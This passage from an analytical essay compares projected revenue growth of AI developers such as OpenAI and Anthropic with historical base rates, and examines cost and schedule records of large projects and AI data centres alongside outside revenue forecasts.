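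They then repeated the check starting from 2025. OpenAI expected sales of about $13 billion that year and had projected $200 billion for 2030, which requires growth of 72.7% a year. No company grew that fast in any of the nearly 3,700 periods that began with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion, or in any of the more than 16,400 that began with sales of at least $6.5 billion. OpenAI's very strong 2025 lowered the growth rate it needed, but also moved it into a class of larger companies, whose growth rates vary less.

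OpenAI has since raised its projection for 2030 to $284 billion. In a follow-up paper, *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) calculated that this requires growth of 85% a year from 2025, which again no company has achieved from a base as large as OpenAI's in 2025.

The first paper also examined Oracle, a software company that is building data centres with OpenAI. Oracle expected its cloud business to grow from $10 billion in the financial year ending in May 2025 to $166 billion five years later, or 75% a year. Among companies that started with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion, growth averaged 5.7% across 4,385 periods and never reached 75%.

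That comparison is less fair to Oracle than to OpenAI. The cloud business supplied only 17% of Oracle's $57.4 billion in sales, and if the rest of Oracle didn't grow, the whole company would grow by about 30% a year. Data on whole companies don't show how fast individual divisions have grown. Oracle also had signed contracts for much of the expected revenue, although Mauboussin and Callahan point out that customers may fail to pay and data centres may open late.

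### What a count of zero means

A growth rate that no company has achieved in 18,897 periods is rare, but its probability is not zero. An estimate of zero could never be revised, however strong the new evidence, because Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, multiplies the initial probability by a factor that depends on that evidence.

Mauboussin and Callahan mention two common ways to estimate a small starting probability when an event has occurred in none of N cases. One is 3/N. If the event has probability p in each case and the cases are independent, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so 3/N is the highest probability still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing. The other is Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability as (s + 1) ÷ (N + 2) after s successes, or 1 ÷ (N + 2) after none. This is the average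 value of p given the count, if every value seemed equally likely beforehand.

| Plan | Growth needed per year | Starting sales in the reference class | Periods | Laplace estimate | 3/N limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 to 2029 | 108% | $2 billion to $5 billion | 18,897 | 0.005% | 0.016% |
| OpenAI, 2025 to 2030 | 72.7% | $10 billion to $15 billion | about 3,700 | 0.027% | 0.081% |
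| OpenAI, 2025 to 2030 | 72.7% | at least $6.5 billion | about 16,400 | 0.006% | 0.018% |
| Oracle's cloud business, 2025 to 2030 | 75% | $8 billion to $12 billion | 4,385 | 0.023% | 0.068% |

These percentages are too low because the periods are not independent. A company's growth from 1990 to 1995 overlaps with its growth from 1991 to 1996, and the average company in the $2 billion to $5 billion class appears in 8.5 periods. Counting companies instead of periods raises the 3/N limit for OpenAI's plan from 0.016% to 0.13%. Even 0.13% is probably too low, because companies also go through the same booms and recessions.

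Both rules also assume that the new company resembles the old ones. They account for the limited size of the sample but not for the possibility that its companies are the wrong comparison, which is the larger worry with AI developers.

Standard deviations are even less reliable here because extreme growth rates are much more common than they would be in a normal distribution. Growth of 108% is about 9.5 standard deviations above the class average, which would practically never happen if growth rates were normally distributed. In an endnote, Mauboussin and Callahan report that about 0.1% of companies grow by 55% to 60% a year. A normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation would put only about 0.0003% of companies in that range, several hundred times fewer.

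The closest case to OpenAI's plan is the internet provider America Online (AOL), which grew by 103% a year from 1997 to 2001, according to Mauboussin and Callahan. That is nearly nine standard deviations above the average, so if growth rates followed a normal distribution, AOL's growth would have been practically impossible too.

### From $10 billion to $100 billion

In October 2025, Epoch AI looked for companies that had grown from about $10 billion in revenue to $100 billion within three years. OpenAI was then planning to grow from $13 billion in 2025 to about $100 billion in 2028, multiplying its revenue by 2.3, 2 and 1.6 in successive years. Epoch AI searched US companies over the past fifty years and excluded growth that came mainly from mergers. It found seven that had grown that much in ten years or less, and one notable case abroad, TikTok's owner ByteDance.

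| Company | Years from about $10 billion to $100 billion | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (plan, from $13 billion) | 3 | 97% |
| ByteDance | 5 | 58% |
| Tesla, Meta | 7 | 39% |
| Nvidia, Apple, Amazon | 8 | 33% |
| Walmart | 9 | 29% |
| Google | 10 | 26% |

Some of the growth averaged in the table was very uneven. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, took eight years, but nearly all of its growth came in two consecutive years, when its revenue slightly more than doubled each year, starting from about $28 billion. Epoch AI called this the most optimistic comparison for OpenAI.

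A search found only two other companies that had more than doubled their annual revenue in a single year from a starting point above $10 billion. Gilead Sciences went from $11 billion in 2013 to $25 billion in 2014 with a new hepatitis C drug, and the gas exporter Cheniere Energy went from $16 billion in 2021 to $33 billion in 2022 when gas prices jumped. Both companies' revenue levelled off and then fell over the following two years.

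The search was not systematic and may have missed cases. Its author had no comprehensive database of company revenue and relied largely on answers from three AI models, though he checked some of those answers by hand. He also looked only for successes, and calculating a success rate would require knowing how many companies reached $10 billion and then grew slowly. Mauboussin and Callahan's data include slow growers but leave out foreign companies such as ByteDance and any company that grew large before it listed. Neither search found a match for OpenAI's plan, and that result is more convincing because the two searches have different gaps.

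Epoch AI also checked whether the market could be large enough to support OpenAI's projected revenue. If AI makes people 10% more productive at work they can do remotely, such work accounts for about 20% of the world's $110 trillion economy, and OpenAI captures 10% of the gain, its revenue would be about $220 billion. That is less than the $284 billion OpenAI now projects for 2030, but raising the assumed productivity gain from 10% to 13% would close the gap. The estimate is too sensitive to its assumptions to rule the plan out, but it shows that the plan requires AI to make a large share of the world's office work noticeably more productive.

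### Inflation, industry and mergers

Readers of the first paper asked whether inflation had distorted the comparison. In the second paper, Mauboussin and Callahan recalculated growth for the $2 billion to $5 billion class with data up to 2025. Removing inflation lowered average growth from 6.9% to 3.7% a year and the standard deviation from 11.1% to 10.6%. Inflation of a few percentage points makes little difference when a plan requires growth of 108%.

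Others suggested comparing OpenAI only with technology companies. The authors replied that no subset of their sample can contain a company that grew faster than the fastest-growing one in the full sample. They attributed the suggestion to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a detailed scenario is more likely than a general one that includes it.

Their reply is correct about the fastest company but not about the odds. The purpose of narrowing the sample is to estimate how likely fast growth is for a software company, which can be more likely than for companies in general. Software companies in the sample grew more slowly on average, by 5.4% a year, but their growth varied more, with a standard deviation of 14.7%. The sample also has only 350 periods for software companies, so their 3/N limit is 0.86%, more than fifty times the limit for the full sample. Much of the apparent certainty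 about OpenAI's plan comes from counting thousands of companies that have little in common with OpenAI.

Mergers inflate the historical growth rates, at least for comparison with a company that plans to grow by selling more. Most of the 25 fastest growth periods in the $2 billion to $5 billion class came mainly from acquisitions. AOL reached 103% a year because it merged with Time Warner, whose sales were more than five times its own. Based on that ratio, AOL's own sales grew only about 40% a year. The faster-growing companies of this century, including Alphabet, Block and Tesla, relied more on increasing their own sales.

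### New technology and a growing economy

A more serious objection is that older companies are a poor guide to AI because it is a new kind of technology. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, while TikTok took nine months and Facebook four and a half years. Mauboussin and Callahan add that companies whose value lies in software, research and other intangible assets have grown faster than others, and at more varied rates. As such companies make up more of the economy, older base rates become less relevant.

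They also give reasons for caution. Many ChatGPT users pay nothing. The 75 years of data include the arrival of the integrated circuit and the commercial internet, both of which spread through the whole economy, as AI may. AI developers also rely on data centres, which are large construction projects and therefore prone to delay.

The internet boom is the best test of this objection in their data. About half of the 25 fastest periods began in the 1990s, and growth rates varied more in that decade than in any other. A new technology can therefore make extreme growth more common. But average growth after inflation was only 4.9% a year, and mergers produced most of the extreme cases.

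Six of the seven US companies Epoch AI looked at reached $100 billion within the past fifteen years, which suggests that companies are getting there faster. Epoch AI says one reason may be that the economy has grown, so a company needs a smaller share of it to reach $100 billion.

Measuring revenue as a share of the economy makes the milestone easier to reach but hardly changes the growth rates. If the economy grows by 5% a year before inflation, OpenAI's planned 85% a year becomes 76% relative to the economy, and an ordinary company's 7% becomes 2%. Changes in the pace of economic growth have also had a modest effect so far. Companies' average growth after inflation ranged from 2.1% a year for periods that began in the 1980s to 7.5% for those that began in the 1960s.

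### Anthropic's growth is outside the historical record

Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion puts it in the same $2 billion to $5 billion class as OpenAI in 2024. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 1,206% higher than a year earlier, according to the amended prospectus, as quoted in *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third quarter's, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion, or 11 times the 2025 figure. That is a cautious assumption, because the company's run rate had reached about $81 billion by the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

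If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter level, its revenue in 2030 would be $68 billion, and its growth since 2025 would still average 71% a year. To beat AOL's 103% without a merger, it would need about $158 billion in 2030. Reaching that from $50 billion in 2026 would take growth of 33% a year, about the average rate at which Apple and Amazon grew from $10 billion to $100 billion.

Historical growth rates would have badly misled a reader judging Anthropic's plan. In 2025, Anthropic projected revenue of $70 billion for 2028, which required growth of 148% a year from its 2025 revenue. The published counts would have suggested that the probability of such growth was far below 1%, although they cover five-year periods rather than three-year ones. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was selling at a rate of nearly $70 billion a year.

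Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026), a search made in April, also found no company in any industry or era that had grown as quickly as Anthropic at this scale without acquisitions. Google came closest among earlier technology companies, with revenue growing from about $400 million in 2002 to $6 billion in 2005. Zoom roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic, but from a much smaller base than Anthropic's. This was a columnist's search rather than a statistical study, but its conclusion agrees with the larger data sets.

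Customers moving from OpenAI to Anthropic explain only part of this growth. Together, the two companies recognised about $17.7 billion of revenue in 2025 and are on course for about $85 billion in 2026, nearly five times as much, although they count some sales differently. Gilead's revenue grew by a factor of 2.3 in one year, the largest such rise Epoch AI found from a base above $10 billion.

Nvidia has also broken its own record, with revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up 103% from $57.0 billion a year earlier. The year-earlier figure is equivalent to about $228 billion a year, eight times the base from which Nvidia started its earlier doublings. But data centres accounted for 93% of the latest quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), and much of that demand comes from companies building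 capacity for AI developers. The growth of Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore closer to one observation of an AI boom than to three separate precedents.

### Choosing a reference class after Anthropic

The estimate from Laplace's rule depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If Anthropic's sales grow by more than 108% a year from 2025 to 2030, the number of successes among all US companies with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion would rise from zero to one, and the estimated probability for the next company would be about 1 in 9,600. In a class that contains only Anthropic, one success in one case would give an estimate of two in three.

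Neither number is usable. The broad class gives a 1950s steelmaker as much weight as Anthropic in judging OpenAI, and the narrow class consists of one company that people noticed because it had grown. A fair class has to select companies by what was known about them at the start, so a class of AI developers should also include those that stayed small, which You and Bye found to be nearly all of them.

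Companies that had already grown extremely fast fall between these extremes. Epoch AI found four whose annual revenue rose from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in three years: Moderna, Cheniere, Uber and Google. Only Google went on to reach $100 billion, and that took another ten years. These companies resemble OpenAI in 2025 much more than the average public company does. They suggest that very fast growth often slows long before revenue reaches $100 billion, but they are too few to show how often. Even though none of the four reached $100 billion as fast as AI developers plan to, the probability of doing so could still be as high as about 53%.

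Anthropic's record so far is mostly evidence of how fast revenue can grow, rather than how long that growth can last. OpenAI's plan for 2030 requires growth that is both fast and sustained. After an estimated $35 billion in 2026, its revenue needs to grow 69% a year for four more years to reach $284 billion, down from the 85% a year needed at the end of 2025. Its latest expectation for 2027, about $105 billion, would require tripling its revenue in one year. Nvidia, the closest precedent from a base of that size, only slightly more than doubled its revenue.

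Growth is certain to slow at some point. You and Bye calculate that if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would equal the current size of the world economy in about six years. They write that if the growth of 2026 came from coding agents passing a threshold of usefulness, it may fade as customers finish adopting them, much as OpenAI's revenue growth slowed from more than tenfold in 2023 to threefold in 2024. But if better models keep opening up new kinds of work, each advance could start another wave of adoption.

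Recent figures show growth slowing somewhat, sometimes abruptly. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then took about four months to double again, though You and Bye caution that the dates and amounts are uncertain. Nvidia's forecast of about $130 billion for its next quarter implies quarterly growth of 12%, down from 20%. Landymore reported that OpenAI grew 50% in one quarter and then did not grow for two months.

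## How accurate plans for very large projects have been, and what that means for data centres

Very large projects usually finish late, and about half go over budget. AI data centres have done better so far. Three sites whose forecasts from late 2025 can be checked reached one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) of power two to four months late. But most of the capacity that OpenAI plans to have by the end of 2028 is still unfinished.

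Construction affects revenue because an AI developer cannot sell computing capacity that hasn't been built. Its sales are limited to the smaller of capacity and demand. Suppose a company forecasts 100 units of each, and each independently turns out to be either 80 or 120 with equal probability. Sales are 120 only if both are high, which happens one time in four, and 80 otherwise. Average sales are therefore 90, so a projection of 100 is too high even though neither forecast is biased. When capacity exceeds demand, the developer often still has to pay for the capacity its customers don't use.

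Delays hurt fast-growing companies most. If revenue follows capacity and both grow smoothly by a factor g a year, a delay of d months produces

log error = −(d ÷ 12) × ln(g).

OpenAI needs growth of about 69% a year to reach its 2030 projection. At that pace, a four-month delay in opening data centres would leave revenue 16% below plan. OpenAI plans to triple its revenue in 2027, and the same delay that year would leave it 31% below plan. These are upper estimates, because a developer with spare computing capacity loses little when a data centre opens late.

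### How often large projects go to plan

Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, has collected data on 16,000 projects from 136 countries and more than 20 fields, including Olympic Games and nuclear power plants. The oldest date from 1910, according to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* Mauboussin and Callahan report that 47.9% of the projects met their budget, 8.5% met both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

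The Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026) gives almost the same rates (about 50%, 8% and 0.5%) for a database of more than 22,000 projects. That database belongs to Alexander Budzier of Oxford, who has written with Flyvbjerg, so the two collections probably overlap.

About 18% of the projects that met their budget were also on time (8.5% divided by 47.9%). An AI developer that expects to grow every quarter should therefore worry more about delays than about construction costs.

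The 0.5% figure is the least certain of the three because few projects have good data on benefits. In 2021, Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester had both cost and benefit figures for 2,062 public projects, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021).

A project that is a week late also counts the same in all three rates as one that is ten years late. A project can also meet its budget and schedule but still fail. Budzier's example is a German supermarket company that spent half a billion euros on an accounting system. The system went live on time and won awards, but a new chief executive scrapped it 15 months later because it didn't suit the business. A data centre could likewise open on time but have too few customers.

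### Forecasts of demand for railways and roads

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2005) compared the traffic forecast that decision-makers had when they approved each project with actual traffic in the first year of operation. It covered 27 rail projects and 183 road projects in 14 countries, which cost about $59 billion in total and were completed between 1969 and 1998.

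| | Average traffic against forecast | Approximate log error | Projects off by more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, 25 projects | 51% lower | −0.72 | 84% |
| Rail, all 27 projects | 40% lower | −0.50 | 85% |
| Road, 183 projects | 9.5% higher | +0.09 | 50% |

The study's main results exclude two German rail projects as outliers because they had far more passengers than forecast. Anyone using the data to judge AI developers should include them, because demand does occasionally far exceed a forecast. Road forecasts were too low about as often as they were too high, but a quarter of them missed by more than 40%.

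Forecasts did not improve over the 30 years. The time between approval and opening made no measurable difference to accuracy, whereas errors in the start-up data grew with the forecast horizon.

Some forecasters mistook an unusual period for a lasting trend. Road traffic in Denmark fell after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and Danish forecasters adjusted their models to match. Traffic then boomed, and within about a decade the average error of their forecasts rose from 3% to 55%.

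Overestimating and underestimating demand are both expensive. Planners of Bangkok's $2 billion Skytrain forecast 2.5 times as many passengers as it got, so trains stood idle and station platforms were too long for the shortened trains. In Britain, some road forecasts were too low, and adding lanes to a busy road costs much more than building them at the start. Anthropic had a similar problem in the third quarter of 2026, when it paid high prices for short-term computing.

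Rail is the closer comparison for AI in one respect, because rail promoters and AI developers both compete hard for funding. But an AI developer sees its sales every day and can order capacity in stages, while a railway's planners make their main forecast before the line has any passengers. Forecast errors should therefore be smaller for capacity ordered a year ahead than for a new railway. A 20-year lease is much more like the railway, because the developer must commit to it before seeing most of the demand.

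### Honest optimism and deliberate exaggeration

Rail forecasts miss mostly in one direction and have not become more accurate as methods improved. Errors caused by poor data and crude models would go in both directions, as road forecast errors do, and would shrink with better methods. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, points instead to honest optimism and deliberate exaggeration to win funding, the same two causes that researchers proposed for start-ups.

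Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected the reasons given for forecast errors in 234 projects. For rail, the second most common reason given was that someone had deliberately slanted the forecast. For roads, the main reasons given were technical, such as outdated data on how many trips people make. This evidence is fairly weak, because some of the reasons came from project managers and others from researchers, and the data don't always show which.

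Selection could also bias the forecasts of funded projects upward, even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased. Suppose ten cities make imprecise forecasts of rail traffic and a government funds the three with the highest. Those three will mostly be cities whose forecasts happened to be too high, so traffic on the new lines will fall short of the forecasts. Investors who give the most money to the AI developers with the highest projections run the same risk.

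Honest optimists will probably welcome a comparison with past projects, but promoters who exaggerate to win funding will ignore it unless inaccurate forecasts are penalised. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends independent reviews, and professional or even criminal penalties for people who persistently mislead. An outsider can use the record of past errors to correct a projection without knowing what caused them.

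### Reference class forecasting in public works

In 2004 the British government began requiring reference class forecasting for large transport projects. A planner plots the cost overruns of similar completed projects, decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and reads off the uplift, the percentage to add to the cost estimate. In a class of 172 road projects, for example, 80% had overruns of 32% or less. Adding 32% to the estimate for a new road therefore leaves a 20% risk of exceeding the budget.

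| Project type | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk | Uplift for a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 23% | 55% | – |

The first practical use was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, Line 2. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plan for the Scottish Parliament and applied the rail uplifts. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives a reference class of 46 projects for these uplifts.

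- For a 50% risk of overrun, the budget was £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million.
- For a 20% risk, it was £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

The promoters' £320 million therefore had less than a 50% chance of being enough. Ove Arup thought even the corrected figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects ready for approval and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% level only for investors who are willing to take a high risk or who have many projects and can use savings on one to cover an overrun on another. Offsetting overruns this way works less well for data centres, because a shortage of power equipment can delay many of them at once.

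The last step is to ask whether the new project is riskier or safer than the class. Planners tend to think theirs is safer, so *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) recommends reducing an uplift only when objective evidence supports it. Budzier found that the strongest warning sign of a large cost overrun was people on the project saying it was unique.

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) acknowledges that a reference class is harder to choose when a project really is new. An AI data centre could count as a building (uplifts of 4% to 51% in the British guidance), as non-standard civil engineering (6% to 66%), or perhaps as an IT project (10% to 200%). Large uplifts can also add to spending, since contractors may use up a reserve simply because it is there.

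### Criticism of the data

Flyvbjerg's databases do not appear to be openly available, so outsiders cannot check them. Chapman (2024), in *Project delivery performance*, used public data on all 138 major English road schemes with completion dates from 2001 to 2016. The typical scheme cost 2.4% more than planned, 42% finished on or under budget, and savings on some schemes outweighed overruns on others. In the second half of the period, the typical scheme cost 6% less than planned, so adding 15% to planned costs would have been far too much.

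The two sets of results are closer than they look. The share of English road schemes within budget was lower than the 47.9% in Flyvbjerg's database, so the disagreement is mostly about the size of the overruns. It also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. A study of 620 Norwegian road projects, which Chapman cites, found a mean overrun of 7.9% but a median of 2.0%. Later English schemes may have stayed within budget partly because the government had begun to require allowances for optimism, which would support Flyvbjerg's method.

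Both researchers have professional interests in the debate. Flyvbjerg owns a consulting company that works on large projects, and Chapman is a vice president of the Association for Project Management.

English roads are a familiar type of project, and one experienced public body commissioned all of them. They are therefore a reasonable comparison for a data centre's tenth building of a standard design, but a poor one for the first campus with its own gas power plant.

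### The fibre boom

Private investors have also built far ahead of demand. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid much more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and Mauboussin and Callahan note that overcapacity and bankruptcies followed. Many people in the industry repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth by a factor of

2^(365 ÷ 100) ≈ 12.6 a year.

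Internet traffic grew roughly as fast as the popular claim, doubling every 100 days, for a short time in the mid-1990s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was later doubling only about once a year. A forecast based on the popular claim would have been about 6 times too high after one year (a log error of −1.84) and about 40 times too high after two.

Demand for fibre was growing quickly, but companies had borrowed and built for much faster growth, and two of the largest, WorldCom and Global Crossing, went bankrupt in 2002. An AI developer could likewise double its revenue every year and still be unable to pay for capacity it had ordered expecting revenue to triple.

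### The delivery record of AI data centres

Data centres have two common measures of capacity. IT power is the amount that the servers can draw, and facility power also includes cooling and other equipment, which typically adds about 30%. Epoch AI estimates both from satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five large sites would reach 1 GW of facility power. For three of them, later entries in its database show roughly when they did:

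| Site | Main users | Forecast | Reached | IT power at that date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | January 2026 | March 2026 | 910 MW | 2 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | xAI, Anthropic | February 2026 | June 2026 | 946 MW | 4 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | July 2026 | November 2026 | 824 MW | 4 months |

The results come from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, and the dates are partly estimates. Abilene's date is the least certain because Oracle, which owns the chips there, said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings but gave no date for the other two.

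Delays of two to four months are small for projects that cost more than $30 billion each, but construction was well advanced when Epoch AI made its forecasts. Counting from the forecast date, reaching 1 GW took about 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as expected. The other two sites, Microsoft's in Fayetteville and Meta's Prometheus, had less capacity than Abilene in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That ranking alone does not show whether they had reached 1 GW.

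A builder's own schedule also slipped at Abilene. The third and fourth buildings were due to be completed in March 2026, according to building permits, but were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, though Epoch AI estimates that they were operational in late May. Even after it opened, Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling.

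Satellite images can make a building look finished before its chips are working. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Epoch AI's *Changelog* halved that estimate after a post by Oracle, and moved the expected opening of the last two buildings from July to November.

### Capacity that is still to come

Most of OpenAI's planned capacity is at sites newer than Abilene. Stargate is the $500 billion data centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In September 2025 the partners announced five more sites, which brought planned capacity to 7 GW and planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). By April 2026 the seven US sites had more than 9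 GW of planned capacity. Epoch AI expected five of them to be complete in the last quarter of 2028. Abilene, the only site operating in April, accounts for about 1.2 GW, or 13% of the total.

The site in Shackelford County, Texas, shows how much a delivery date depends on what counts as delivery. Its developer, Vantage, planned to hand over the first building in late 2026, before the servers were running. A state filing now lists February 2027 as the end of construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installation and testing, and estimates that the building will be operational in August 2027. Comparing August 2027 with late 2026 would overstate the delay, since much of the gap is installation time.

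The New Mexico site has a more serious problem. In March 2026 the state's land office blocked a pipeline meant to supply gas to the site's 2.45 GW of fuel cells. The research firm SemiAnalysis said in July that the project could be delayed by one or two years, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026) reported that in September Oracle sent the site's developer such a notice over energy delays, warning that events outside a company's control may keep it from meeting its obligations. Oracle said the planned start date had not changed, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected completion in late 2028.

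The record should also include cancelled plans, such as OpenAI's plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, which it dropped in early 2026. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, attributes the decision to financing difficulties, power delays and changed forecasts of demand. Microsoft took over a 900 MW site next door. OpenAI got 57% of the capacity in the larger plan for Abilene, but said it would build elsewhere instead, so the company as a whole may not fall short.

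### What the data centres cost

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether these projects stayed within budget. Epoch AI estimates the cost so far at $31.2 billion for Abilene, $39.3 billion for New Carlisle and $35.8 billion for Colossus 2. Each of these figures, like the projection for Shackelford, works out at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. This suggests that Epoch AI multiplies capacity by a standard cost. If so, its figures cannot show whether a particular site went over budget.

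Announced budgets are hard to use because they cover different costs. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives $11 billion for New Carlisle, less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate, probably because the announced figure leaves out most of the chips. The same article called the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when seven of its 30 planned buildings were running.

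In its November 2025 overview, Epoch AI put the typical cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for IT hardware. If everything except the hardware cost 40% more than planned, which is the British uplift for rail at the 50% level, the total would rise by about 13%. Construction overruns therefore threaten a data centre's budget less than a railway's, unless chip prices also rise.

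### Standard buildings and scarce power

Projects that repeat a standard, or modular, design tend to succeed more often than unique ones, as Mauboussin and Callahan note. Abilene consists of eight buildings with about 103 MW of IT power each. Modular design helps revenue as well as costs, because each building can serve customers as soon as it opens, whereas a tunnel earns nothing until it is finished. OpenAI had two buildings at Abilene in use while construction continued on the others.

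The builder, Crusoe, finished the first two buildings in 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview has measured. The next two took longer, although repetition should have made them quicker. Standardising the buildings cannot prevent delays in getting power or chips. In Northern Virginia, the wait for a grid connection grew from two years to as much as seven, and buyers of the most efficient large gas turbines can also wait up to seven years.

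OpenAI's partners responded by building their own power plants with smaller turbines derived from jet engines. This was expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building without chips. Cleanview argues that this approach was also slow, since New Carlisle, which uses grid power, reached 1 GW first.

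But Colossus 2 has its own gas turbines too, and it took only about 15 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW, against about 25 for New Carlisle. So the difference between Abilene and New Carlisle may be due more to the builders' experience or local conditions than to the choice of power source.

Delays seem to be common across the industry, though the available estimates are rough. The firm SynMax analysed satellite images and identified possible delays at 40% of AI data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*). OpenAI replied that its construction was on schedule. Patrizio (2026) warned in July that up to 50% of the data centre capacity slated for 2026 could be delayed (*Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Both estimates count possible delays, so the actual share could be much lower.

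By October 2026, developers had delayed, withdrawn or failed to get approval for at least 47 large US projects that year, according to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, a Korean news item based on the Financial Times. The article doesn't give the total number of projects, so we can't calculate a failure rate from it. It attributes the problems to power, permits and financing, and says that AI companies in a hurry for capacity had relied on inexperienced builders. Anthropic might be able to cancel its $45 billion contract with Nscale, one of its suppliers, if Nscale failed to finance its West Virginia site or delivered it late. Anthropic would then avoid the cost but have to find the capacity elsewhere.

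## How outside forecasters of AI revenue have done

Correcting a company's projection is worthwhile only if outsiders can forecast better than the company, and so far few have. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was 13% above the company's year-ahead projection, and its 2026 revenue will be about 20% above. Most outside forecasts for those years were too low by even more. Extending OpenAI's past growth was about as accurate as the company's own projections, but the same method badly underestimated Anthropic's revenue.

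### FutureSearch on OpenAI

The forecasting company FutureSearch has published the most detailed outside forecasts of OpenAI's revenue. In May 2025, its *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* gave a median forecast of $39 billion for the run rate in mid-2027, with an 80% range of $11 billion to $70 billion. FutureSearch started from an estimated run rate of $8 billion in March 2025. It forecast consumer subscriptions, business subscriptions and AI agents separately, and assumed that API sales would stay a fixed share of the total. It then used judgement to allow for competition, tensions with Microsoft, departing researchers and a shortage of data centres.

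OpenAI passed $39 billion in August 2026, about ten months early. Its run rate will still be within the forecast range if it grows by less than 40% between November 2026 and the end of June 2027. The lower end of that range was the median divided by 3.5, while the upper end was only 1.8 times the median, so the forecasters left much more room for revenue to fall short of the median than to exceed it. Their median case included just $3.7 billion from agents and no AI software engineers.

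FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, also doubted OpenAI's projection of $125 billion in revenue for 2029. In the Gradient Flow interview *OpenAI’s $125B Claim*, he called it "plausible in theory but highly implausible in practice." He argued that free rivals would limit ChatGPT subscriptions and that API customers could switch providers too easily for prices to hold. That left agents as the remaining source of growth, and OpenAI earned almost nothing from them at the time.

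Schwarz was right that agents would drive growth. But he also thought Anthropic's reliance on API sales made it vulnerable, and its revenue then reached $33.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The $125 billion projection cannot be checked yet, but it already looks less extreme. Reaching it required growth of 102% a year from OpenAI's 2024 revenue, compared with about 53% a year from the estimate for 2026.

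FutureSearch has since raised its forecast substantially. In November 2026, its *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026) gave a median of $95 billion for mid-2027, with an 80% range of $64 billion to $145 billion. If the new median is right, OpenAI would then need to grow only about 15% a year to reach $125 billion in 2029. The new median also matches the total in FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025), which described how OpenAI might earn enough to pay for an extremely rapid advance in AI, with two thirds of the money coming from agents. In 2025, that total was well outside FutureSearch's 80% range.

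Most of the revision came within five months, as OpenAI's run rate rose:

| Forecast made | Latest reported run rate | Median forecast for mid-2027 | Implied growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | about $25 billion | $42 billion | 1.6 |
| August 2026 | just over $40 billion | $64.5 billion | 1.7 |
| November 2026 | about $50 billion | $95 billion | 2.4 |

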